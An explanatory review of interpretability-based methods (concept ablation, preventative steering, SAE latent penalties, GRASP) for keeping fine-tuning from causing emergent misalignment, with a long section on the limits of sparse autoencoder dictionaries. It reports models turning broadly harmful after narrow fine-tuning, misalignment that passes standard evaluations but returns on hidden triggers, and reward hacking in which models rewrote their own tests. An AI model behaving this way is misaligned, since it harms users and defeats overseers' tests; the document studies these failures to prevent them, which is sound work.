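# Controlling what fine-tuning teaches through a model's internals when the unwanted concept is not known in advance

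## Directions inside a model and how training can block them

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, more specific set of data or tasks. Although the model trains only on the examples in that set, its behaviour on other questions can also change, sometimes in unwanted ways. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to prevent these unwanted changes by acting on the model's internal activity during fine-tuning. The trainer identifies patterns of activity that accompany the unwanted behaviour and keeps training from strengthening them. A person or procedure has to choose these patterns, and how much must be known beforehand to do so, and what happens when some are missed, are open questions.

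### Why the examples leave the behaviour open

A model fine-tuned on requests for code answered with insecure code can fit those examples by writing insecure code whenever someone asks for code, or by harming users wherever it can. Both policies produce the same completions on the training set, so they have the same training loss, which measures only how well the model predicts those completions. But if a user says they are bored and asks for a suggestion, only the second policy would lead the model to suggest something harmful. Something other than the training data must therefore determine which policy the model learns.

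Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, measured how wide this freedom can be in a small synthetic setting. They pretrained 278 six-layer transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two segments joining pairs of cities, using only examples in which all four cities lay in the Americas or all four lay elsewhere. The median model's accuracy on new examples of that kind was 0.89. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on unmixed examples was a good predictor of which models would do well. When Yang and Park fed the cities' true coordinates into the network's internal activity during both pretraining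 and fine-tuning, accuracy on mixed examples rose from 0.17 to 0.90, while shuffled coordinates left it at 0.17. This result illustrates, in a toy setting, the premise behind all the methods below, that changing what a network represents changes how it generalises even when the fine-tuning data stay the same.

In language models the best-studied case is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful or deceptive behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues, who discovered it, fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected and 6% on a preregistered set of 48. As a control,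 they fine-tuned on the same vulnerable code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Secure code did not cause it either, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The vulnerable code alone therefore cannot explain the broad misalignment. The two insecure data sets differ in what the code implies about whoever is supplying it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the insecure-code effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and also produced it with bad advice on eight other subjects, from health to car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not produce it. The educational control has replicated less well. In Nadaf's runs on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, the models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of samples and the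 educational ones in 4.5 to 8.0%, which if anything reverses the expected order. However, in 69% of the groups of test prompts, the first training step on the insecure data moved the model further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the educational data did. The framing therefore affected the training signal, even though the effect did not appear in the finished models' answers at that scale.

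The same data can also generalise differently depending on the starting checkpoint or training method. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that one insecure-code fine-tuning recipe made some pretraining checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using different training methods. The model gave 3.4% misaligned answers after low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and 0.3% when they updated every weight.

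Some researchers think the word "emergent" overstates the phenomenon. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could predict before any fine-tuning which prompts would draw harmful answers afterwards. Prompts closer to the training data in the original model's internal space drew worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across twelve combinations of model and data set. Converting the data from advice to code, or the reverse, without changing its content cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces an apparently instant recovery from misalignment largely to a difference in response length between data sets. These results are good reasons to distrust any single percentage, but they don't count against underdetermination. The finding about distance tends to support it, because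 it links the spread of the behaviour to what the model represented before fine-tuning.

Even when several policies fit the data, ordinary training may not reach them equally often. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under a range of learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no clear case. They cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who concluded that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one. If that is right, a trainer who wants the narrow solution has to add some pressure that the data do not provide.

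### Activations, directions and latents

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of numbers (5,120 of them in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct). Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. A direction is a unit vector in the same space as the activations. The component of an activation along a direction measures how strongly the model represents whatever the direction stands for.

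Two dimensions are enough to see the arithmetic. Let the activation be h = (2, 1) and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The component of h along v is the dot product:

h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

The part of h that lies along v is therefore 2.0 × v = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves the rest of h, (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is zero.

Directions can come from a dictionary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

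h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and it has a fixed direction d and an activation strength z that varies from token to token. For any given token, almost all of the z values are zero. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They named one of these latents "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the activations made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

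Wang and colleagues note that the concepts for the training task, such as producing insecure code, differ from those for the broad effect, such as being generally evil. A trainer who lists the concepts in the training data would probably write down the narrow task the data are meant to teach and miss the direction that carries the unwanted generalisation.

### Three operations on the activations

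Ablation during training removes the component along the chosen directions on every forward pass of fine-tuning:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

With several mutually perpendicular directions, the trainer subtracts one such term for each. In the example, later layers receive (0.8, −0.6) instead of (2, 1). The backward pass goes through the same projection, so the gradient that reaches earlier layers through that point also has no component along v. If changing an earlier weight would only move the activation along v, the change would not affect the output, so the weight gets no gradient. The projection removes the component only at the layers where the trainer applies it, and a later layer can still add it back. After fine-tuning, the trainer removes the projection and runs the model normally.

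In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced a version of this called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes CAFT as ablating labelled concept directions from the residual stream. Drake and Eberstadt report that the directions came from either SAEs or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They also report that ablating the PCA directions cut emergent misalignment from training on insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

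Nadaf projected a small subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, and adherence to this narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Both figures come from the same alignment scores, so we cannot tell from them whether the ablation removed a misaligned disposition or the capacity to represent any bad character at all.

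Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction instead of removing it:

h̃ = h + εv

Chen and colleagues proposed this for what they called persona vectors, directions for traits such as sycophancy or hallucination. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, give the rationale: with the trait already present in the activations, the optimiser has no need to encode it in the weights. The trainer takes the vector away when fine-tuning ends. (A persona vector is a difference between two average activations and need not have length 1, so the strength of the push depends on its length as well as on ε.)

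Adding a constant vector to an activation does not alter the formula for the gradient, but it changes the activation at which the gradient is evaluated. Suppose that the loss on the bad examples is lowest when the component along v equals 3. Without steering, h = (2, 1) has a component of 2, so training raises it. With ε = 2, the steered activation is (3.2, 2.6), which has a component of 4, so training lowers it until the model's own contribution is 1. Once the steering vector is removed, the component is 1, lower than the original 2.

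In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured much the same effect in real training, which is messier. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers while adding an "evil" vector at one layer. At the start of training, the average cosine between that vector and the direction of descent was 0.0122 without steering, which means that training was amplifying the trait, and −0.0214 with steering. After training, the steered model's activations projected less onto the vector than those of the untouched model, and its "evil" score was 33.3 out of 100 instead of 91.7. Steering the other way had the opposite effect when Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice. They steered it away from its misalignment direction during training, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. This is consistent with the arithmetic above,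 because a model held below the level that fits the data has more to learn, and it keeps what it learned once the steering stops.

Steering can also have little effect on its target but a large effect on other behavior. In Tang and colleagues' audit of three models, a hallucination vector at the highest strength left hallucination scores at 70% or above. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same vector cut the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench test from 72.3% to 4.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the hallucination data had probably weakened the model's refusals, so part of the drop may come from restoring them. Even so, a vector's label doesn't reliably indicate everything that training with it will change.

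Two experiments suggest that neither operation works simply by deleting part of the gradient. Grant and colleagues left the forward pass alone and removed only the gradient's component along the evil vector, at every layer. The evil score was 89.6, compared with 90.0 without the change. Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the weight gradient and got 26.6% misaligned answers, compared with 26.7% without the projection, though those runs trained fewer of the model's matrices than the ablation runs did. When Grant and colleagues instead reversed the component so that it pushed against the trait, the score fell to 0.5, but they could not continue beyond one epoch (one full pass through the data) without wrecking the model's coherence.

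A latent penalty puts a milder opposing push into the loss function. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, run a frozen copy of the base model beside the model in training, pass both sets of activations through an SAE, and compare a chosen set of latents. Write z for a latent's strength in the model in training and z⁰ for its strength in the frozen copy on the same token. The training objective is

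L_total = L_SFT + λ L_block

where L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the contribution to L_block is

ReLU(z − z⁰)²

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If z⁰ is 1.0 and training raises z to 1.5, the penalty is 0.25. If training lowers z to 0.7, the penalty is zero. For latents that fall with misalignment, the two terms swap places. L_block sums these penalties over the chosen latents and averages them over the tokens of the training completions.

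The penalty acts only through the gradient and leaves the model's forward pass unchanged. It has no effect until a latent passes its base level in the unwanted direction, and then it pushes the latent back in proportion to the excess. Ustaomeroglu and Qu apply it at layer 20 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so its gradient reaches only the parameters up to that layer, and the layers above are trained by the fine-tuning loss alone.

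With 20 latents and bad financial advice as the narrow task, ordinary fine-tuning led to 40% misaligned answers on unrelated prompts. Setting λ to 1,000 reduced this to 21%, and the model still gave bad financial advice about as reliably as before. Setting λ to 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers became incoherent. Freezing the layers above the block worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its normal level. These figures are for one epoch of training, and misalignment gradually rose again when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer. The results are still relevant to the search by Zhang and colleagues, which found no narrower solution in a different model. Here, once the loss favored it, training found a policy that fits the bad advice nearly as well and causes much less misalignment on unrelated prompts.

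All three operations take a set of directions as input: the subspace to project out, the vector to add, or the latents to penalise and the sign of each. The formulas don't determine these directions, and arbitrary ones have little effect. Nadaf's random subspace changed almost nothing, a random vector of the same length as Grant and colleagues' evil vector left 98% of the trait in place, and penalising random latents gave Ustaomeroglu and Qu at most a partial reduction. The directions that worked came from contrasts that the researchers designed with bad behaviour in mind. Nadaf had the model read the same answers after a reckless description of the speaker and after a cautious one, Grant and colleagues compared evil answers with harmless ones, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu started from a model that was already misaligned.

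## What each method must be told about the unwanted behaviour

All the researchers who found effective directions had some bad behaviour in mind, but they knew different things about it. Some could name it, while others had a model that already behaved badly or a way to recognise a bad answer. A trainer can have one of these without the others, so "knowing the concept in advance" covers at least six separate inputs, and the methods differ in which they need.

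### Six kinds of prior knowledge

The most familiar input is a name, such as "sycophancy" or "evil". To get a direction, someone has to turn the name into contrasting examples. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, did this for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. They trained small language models by reinforcement learning on coding problems and let the models rewrite the tests that determined their reward. They started with three names that seemed relevant, "shortcut", "deception" and "evaluation awareness", and wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each. The sentences were about subjects other than coding, and the two in each pair were as alike as possible except for the concept. Wu and Tang computed each direction as the average difference between the model's activations on the two sentences across 60 of the pairs, and used the other 20 as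 a check.

Examples can also do without a name. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained an image classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using pictures in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird near water. The labels gave the model no reason to use the bird rather than the background. To correct this, they put 64 birds on both backgrounds and computed

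δ = average of (z_water − z_land), v = δ / ‖δ‖

where z is the model's activation for an image and ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. They then penalised the classifier for letting its output change along v. Accuracy on the worst-served combination of bird and background rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. Nobody needs a word for the background to do this, but someone has to know that the background is the thing to vary.

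The examples should also differ in little besides the concept, because Fel and colleagues note that the specification is "only as precise as the direction". Suppose the output is the dot product w · z and the concept's true direction is v = (1, 0), but something else varied with the concept in the examples, so the trainer's estimate is v̂ = (0.8, 0.6). A model with w = (0.6, −0.8) gets no penalty, because w · v̂ = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Its output still changes by w · v = 0.6 for each unit of the real concept.

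Nadaf's contrast between a reckless and a cautious speaker combines a description with examples. Nadaf wrote 12 pairs of such descriptions and extracted the subspace from the original model alone, which shows that a trainer can find an effective subspace before any bad training run. But Betley and colleagues had already published the effect that the descriptions were meant to capture, so the result doesn't show that a trainer could have found the subspace before anyone knew about emergent misalignment.

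Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead start from a misaligned checkpoint, a saved model that already shows the unwanted behaviour, which they get by fine-tuning on bad financial advice with no protection. They also need prompts that bring the behaviour out, and take 44 from Wang and colleagues. These cover matters such as deception and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and are not specific to finance. Finally, they need a judge, a separate language model that grades the severity of each answer from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 counts as misaligned. They penalise latents that differ between the original and misaligned models and that, when steered, change how often answers count as misaligned.

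Ustaomeroglu and Qu present it as an advantage that this procedure doesn't require anyone to specify concepts to block beforehand, as other methods do. However, it still relies on a description of the unwanted behaviour, supplied through the prompts and the rubric rather than a list of directions. The rubric defines higher grades as more harmful or deceptive behaviour, and the prompts come from people who had thought about where such behaviour might appear.

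Even so, a rubric can be much vaguer than a list of concepts, because recognising a behaviour in a finished answer can take much less foresight than describing it. Wu and Tang tested a penalty from an outside judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, which they asked only whether an attempt appeared to exploit or hack the evaluator, without mentioning rewriting tests. In Phi-4-mini-instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, this penalty cut the rate of hacking from 99.9% to 31.6%, while their own best penalty based on a direction cut it to 24.9%.

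A reader is a person or another model that examines candidate directions and decides which are bad, whereas a judge grades answers. CAFT, the concept ablation method of Casademunt and colleagues, needs a reader because the SAE or PCA that supplies its directions does not show which ones are unwanted. GRASP, the method proposed in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, needs no labels because it takes its directions from the weight changes in an ordinary fine-tune on the same data. The paper still advises trainers to inspect the directions and decide whether they are worth removing.

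The table shows what each method uses to choose its directions. A blank cell means the method's description does not mention that input. The description of CAFT comes from *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, and the descriptions of preventative steering come from Drake and Eberstadt and from Tang and colleagues. "Reliance penalty" is the method of Fel and colleagues, and "persona-subspace ablation" is Nadaf's.

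| Method | Name or description | Contrasting examples | Misaligned checkpoint | Eliciting prompts | Judge of answers | Reader of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAFT | Yes | | | | | Yes |
| Preventative steering | Yes | Yes | | | | |
| Persona-subspace ablation | Yes | Yes | | | | |
| Reliance penalty | | Yes | | | | |
| Advantage Modification | Yes | Yes | To choose among three names | | To choose among three names | |
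| BLOCK-EM | | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| GRASP | | | An ordinary fine-tune on the same data | | | Advised |

Advantage Modification is Wu and Tang's method. It lowers the reward for attempts whose activations lie unusually far along a chosen direction. The three names gave Wu and Tang three directions, and they decided which one to use by looking at training runs where hacking had already happened and they could tell which attempts were hacks. (The judge in this case was a simple check for rewritten tests.)

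### The dependence argument

These inputs suggest that a control can reach no further than the knowledge of the people who set it up. Step by step, the argument is:

1. The operation needs a set of directions.
2. Someone or something chooses the set by a criterion.
3. The criterion refers to the unwanted behaviour, through at least one of the six inputs.
4. Therefore, if nobody can specify or recognise a behaviour, the control does not cover it.

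*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* raises the problem that nobody can label a side effect that hasn't been identified, so methods that need labels can't target it. Emergent misalignment was a surprising discovery, and fine-tuning may have other side effects that are still unknown.

Ablation, preventative steering and latent penalties all need directions, but a trainer could use a control that doesn't, such as KL regularisation. This penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of the original model, whatever the cause. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried it on six subjects and found that, for a similar reduction in misalignment, it typically damaged the narrow task more than their latent penalty did. One would expect this, since KL regularisation penalises wanted and unwanted changes alike.

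Another option is to fine-tune on harmless data first. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that each of four such data sets lowered GPT-4.1's average misalignment after later harmful training. But on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, two data sets matched to the subject of the harmful advice increased misalignment when the later training used risky financial advice. Methods that don't use directions may also need a description of the unwanted behaviour. For example, inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for that behaviour to the training prompts, so the trainer must be able to write the request.

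A trainer might also avoid choosing which directions to block by blocking a very large share of them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that misalignment fell further as they penalised more latents, but they penalised only 20 to 100 latents from a dictionary of about 131,000, all chosen by their selection procedure. The result is therefore little evidence about the effects of blocking indiscriminately. Blocking every direction would also prevent the model from learning the narrow task.

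The claim that the criterion must refer to the behaviour is easier to dispute, because the criterion could be purely statistical. GRASP selects the strongest single pattern in the weight changes at each place where fine-tuning modifies the model. It assumes that the unwanted factor changes the weights in the same way on every example, while a complex task changes them in many different ways. On insecure code, the directions it found worked at least as well as directions built from answers labelled by a judge. I think this is a counterexample to the third step as stated, but it replaces knowledge of the behaviour with an assumption about its form. The strongest pattern could also be something the trainer wants, which is why the advice to inspect it matters.

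In one comparison, Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the misaligned checkpoint and the 44 prompts but chose the 20 latents whose average strength had shifted most, without testing whether steering those latents changed the judge's grades. Penalising them reduced misalignment only partly, and the full procedure did substantially better. In this model, then, how much a latent shifted during training was a poor indicator of whether it caused the misalignment, and the judge's grades provided additional information.

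Directions chosen for one behaviour may also affect others. The latents that Ustaomeroglu and Qu found using bad financial advice also reduced misalignment after training on other subjects, although the judge checked for the same broad kinds of harm each time. Tang and colleagues' hallucination vector led to extra refusals, which were welcome, but their sycophancy vector had harmful side effects. With it, the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. These are single runs, so the changes may be noise, especially the smaller one.

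The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one in its fourth step. A control may affect a behaviour that nobody specified, but the trainer has little reason to expect the effect to be large enough, or even in the right direction, and may not think to measure it.

### Four hard cases

Emergent misalignment was unforeseen. Before Betley and colleagues reported it, a trainer listing the risks of training on insecure code would have had little reason to include praise for dictators, and so would have had neither a name for the behaviour nor contrasting examples of it. Recognising the behaviour was much easier, because someone only had to ask the fine-tuned model about something other than code. A trainer who routinely ran a broad set of safety prompts could have noticed the problem after one bad run and used that model as the misaligned checkpoint. This approach would miss a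 change that the judge's rubric does not count as bad, such as a drift in political opinions when the rubric covers only harm and deception.

A trainer may also foresee a behaviour but describe it wrongly. "Deception" is a reasonable description of a model that rewrites its own tests, but Wu and Tang's deception direction followed the rate of hacking only weakly and inconsistently during training. The same was true of their evaluation awareness direction, and only their shortcut direction followed the rate closely. All three directions had passed Wu and Tang's check, ranking the two sentences correctly in all 20 held-out pairs. In a separate comparison, the shortcut score distinguished hacking attempts from others with an AUC of 97.0, where 50 is chance, while unrelated directions such as verbosity and formality scored between 51 and 57.

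The check on sentence pairs showed that each direction represented the concept it was named after, but it could not show whether that concept matched the hacking. Wu and Tang did not report training with the deception direction, so we don't know how much worse it would have worked. A trainer who had thought only of deception, and had no hacking runs to compare it with, would have had no warning from the check.

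Some behaviour becomes recognisable only after training. A method like BLOCK-EM can still work in that case, since the trainer can use the bad model to find directions, then discard it and train again. Late recognition becomes a serious problem when the usual prompts don't bring the behaviour out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three ways of reducing emergent misalignment: mixing harmless data into the training set, fine-tuning afterwards on examples of good behaviour, and inoculation prompting. The resulting models behaved well under standard evaluation but became misaligned in contexts that resembled the original training data or, after inoculation, the inoculation prompt.

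According to the paper, such triggers can be hard to predict or list in advance. A trainer may have a misaligned checkpoint and a competent judge, but without prompts that contain the trigger, they will conclude that the model is aligned. None of these three interventions acts on chosen directions, but any method that uses a fixed set of prompts to find its directions could also miss the behaviour if those prompts don't contain the trigger.

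Sometimes the trainer knows exactly what the unwanted behaviour is but cannot separate it from the narrow task. In the bad medical advice task, for example, the instructions for generating the training data ask for subtly harmful answers. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* points out that a model that learns this task perfectly is misaligned on medical questions by construction. The trainer can at most aim for a model that gives bad advice about medicine and behaves well on everything else.

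Nadaf's ablation removed the bad advice along with the broad misalignment, so it did not separate the two. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser on one subject may be part of the disposition that the subspace carries, in which case a more accurate estimate of the subspace would not help. Nadaf's alignment scores are not enough to determine whether this is true. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's latent penalty came closer to separating behaviour by context, so the outcome may depend on which directions a trainer blocks and how strongly, as well as on the task.

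## What a dictionary of features leaves out

BLOCK-EM can act only on the latents in a dictionary. The same is true of CAFT when it takes its directions from an SAE. If no latent represents the unwanted concept, neither a better judge nor a more careful reader will find one. If the dictionary represents only part of the concept, the protection depends on how much of the concept's direction the chosen latents cover.

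### Calculating coverage

Suppose that the model represents an unwanted concept along a unit direction u, and that the trainer blocks two perpendicular unit directions whose cosines with u are 0.6 and 0.5. The part of u that lies in the blocked plane has squared length

0.6² + 0.5² = 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61

The block therefore covers 61% of the squared length of u. The remaining component has length √0.39 ≈ 0.62 and passes through the projection unchanged. Later weights could make up for the loss by amplifying this component about 1.6 times, so 61% coverage does not mean 61% less of the behaviour.

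Two latents in an SAE need not be perpendicular, and adding the squares then counts their shared part twice. If the two blocked directions have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, the coverage is

(0.6² + 0.5² − 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.43 / 0.91 ≈ 0.47

Coverage depends only on the space that the blocked directions span, so any other pair in the same plane would give the same figure.

A trainer cannot calculate this for a real behaviour without knowing u. Contrasting examples can give an estimate of u, but a trainer with that estimate could block it directly and would not need the dictionary.

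### Reconstruction error and rare concepts

An SAE rebuilds an activation h only approximately. The difference between h and the rebuilt version is the reconstruction error, which no latent represents. A latent penalty compares only the strengths of latents, so fine-tuning can change the error freely as long as the chosen latents keep the same strengths.

The error is large and shrinks slowly as dictionaries grow. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review a 2024 study by Engels and colleagues, who fitted a curve to the error of public dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. With m latents, the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary fails to explain is about

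0.186 + 2.708 × m^(−0.317)

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. The curve never falls below 18.6%, but that floor is extrapolated beyond the sizes that Engels and colleagues measured.

Unexplained variance is a poor guide to what is missing, however. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's vector for a concept into two parts, with the smaller part holding a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. They then swapped one part at a time with the matching part of a second concept's vector. Swapping the smaller part brought the second concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the larger part. The model is proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication. If the result holds more widely, the fifth of the variance that a large dictionary misses could contain most of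 an unwanted behaviour or none of it.

When researchers know what a model should represent, they can directly measure what a dictionary misses. Shi and colleagues report that, in models trained on chess games, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 on a test of how well single latents identify facts about the board. Linear probes, classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct answers, scored 0.98. The models therefore represented facts for which the dictionaries had no good latent.

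Rare concepts are especially likely to lack a latent. SAE training minimises the average error, and missing a concept that appears on very few tokens adds little to that average. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in 2026 with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some much more frequent than others. Two common types of SAE with 3,200 latents explained 71% of the variance. But only 7 to 9% of the true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and almost all of these were among the most frequent. A latent at that threshold covers 64% of the direction. Other types of SAE recovered up to 43% of the directions, so the result depends heavily on the design.

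Some of a dictionary may also go unused. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that in standard SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 20% never activated. It reduced this share almost to zero by tying the direction that detects each latent more closely to the direction that the latent adds back. This frees capacity, but the extra latents may still not represent the concepts a trainer wants to block.

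### Splitting and absorption

A concept may also be divided among several latents. In early work on SAEs, Cunningham and colleagues found that a wider dictionary replaced one latent for apostrophes with several for different contexts, and they interpreted the new latents as more precise units. Makelov and colleagues later found that the training objective can reward splitting even when the data has no finer structure. They generated data from two clusters in 100 dimensions, and a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss from error and sparsity than the best dictionary of two.

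Shi and colleagues also report a case from GPT-2 small where a single yes-or-no attribute was spread over at least ten latents. These were active on small, mostly separate sets of prompts, with no obvious meaning. If an unwanted concept were split this way, penalizing three of the ten latents would affect only some of the prompts where the concept appears.

Absorption is harder to notice, because the dictionary still contains a latent that seems to represent the whole concept. Let w₁ be the direction for harmful advice and w₂ a perpendicular direction that is active only when the harmful advice is medical. A harmful medical answer then has the activation w₁ + w₂. A dictionary with one latent for each direction needs both latents at strength 1 to reconstruct this activation. The sparsity penalty grows with the sum of the strengths, which is 2 here. If the second latent has the direction w₁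 + w₂ instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone at strength 1 (or 1.41 if every latent must have length 1). Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, so the smaller penalty gives the second one a lower training loss. Its general latent responds to harmful advice except when the advice is medical.

This affects latent penalties and ablation differently. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activation on a medical question from 0 to w₁ + w₂. The general latent stays at zero, so a penalty on it is also zero. Ablating its direction would still remove w₁, because the projection does not depend on whether the latent is active. But a trainer who searches for latents that became more active would not find the general one on these questions, so they might never ablate it.

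Chanin and colleagues described absorption in 2024 using a simple concept, the first letter of a word. In Gemma-2-2B, one latent detected words beginning with S fairly well (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect) but did not activate on the word "short". A latent specific to that word carried the information instead. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter by more than 6 logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its output probabilities), while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. The cosine similarity between this latent's direction and a linear probe for the letter was only 0.12, so a search for latents similar to the probe would probably have missed it.

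Later work suggests that absorption depends partly on how the dictionary is trained. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 dictionaries on eight tests. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 worsened absorption for every design except Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a series of nested dictionaries. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma-2-2B while randomly replacing 30% of the input tokens with dots. With 20 latents active per token, this raised the score on the absorption test from 90.8 to 94.6, where higher means less absorption. With 160 active latents, the score was about 99 with or without the replacement. The test covers only first letters, so it is unclear whether absorption of a concept such as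 harmful advice would fall as much.

### Concepts that share a latent

A latent can also combine concepts that the model represents separately. This depends heavily on L0, the average number of latents active per token. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value and that many public dictionaries are below it. Researchers had generally treated L0 as only a trade-off between sparsity and accuracy.

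Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest toy model has five perpendicular features, two of which are active on average. The first tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with L0 set to 2 learned all five correctly. With L0 at 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature, even though training had started from the correct solution. When they made the correlations negative, each of those latents took on a negative amount of the first feature instead.

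They then built a toy model with 50 features in 100 dimensions, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 set to 5, every latent mixed several features. This mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to five active latents. Training therefore moves away from the correct features when L0 is too low, because a latent that contains a little of each correlated feature can stand in for those the limit excludes. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct.

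Nobody knows the true features in real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b and measured how similar the latents' directions were, since mixing should make them more alike. Similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100. The two measures agree less well at high L0, so they are better for ruling out very low settings than for identifying the right one.

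Blocking a mixed latent removes some of the unwanted concept and some of whatever occurs with it, which may be part of the narrow task. It can also push training the wrong way if the latent contains a negative amount of a useful concept. Some mixed latents reflect the model accurately, because, as Shi and colleagues note, models themselves sometimes merge correlated features. In that case no dictionary could give the trainer separate directions to block.

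### Different dictionaries from different seeds

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights can produce different lists of features. Many dictionaries have almost the same training loss, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that only about 30% of features recur between runs with different seeds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that frequent and clear features tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary much more.

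Other estimates are far higher. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in a dictionary of 3,072 had a counterpart in another dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This standard is loose because a direction at the threshold accounts for only 49% of its counterpart's squared length. Agreement also depends on the training method. Brzozowski and Chung found that their method made dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B more similar across seeds.

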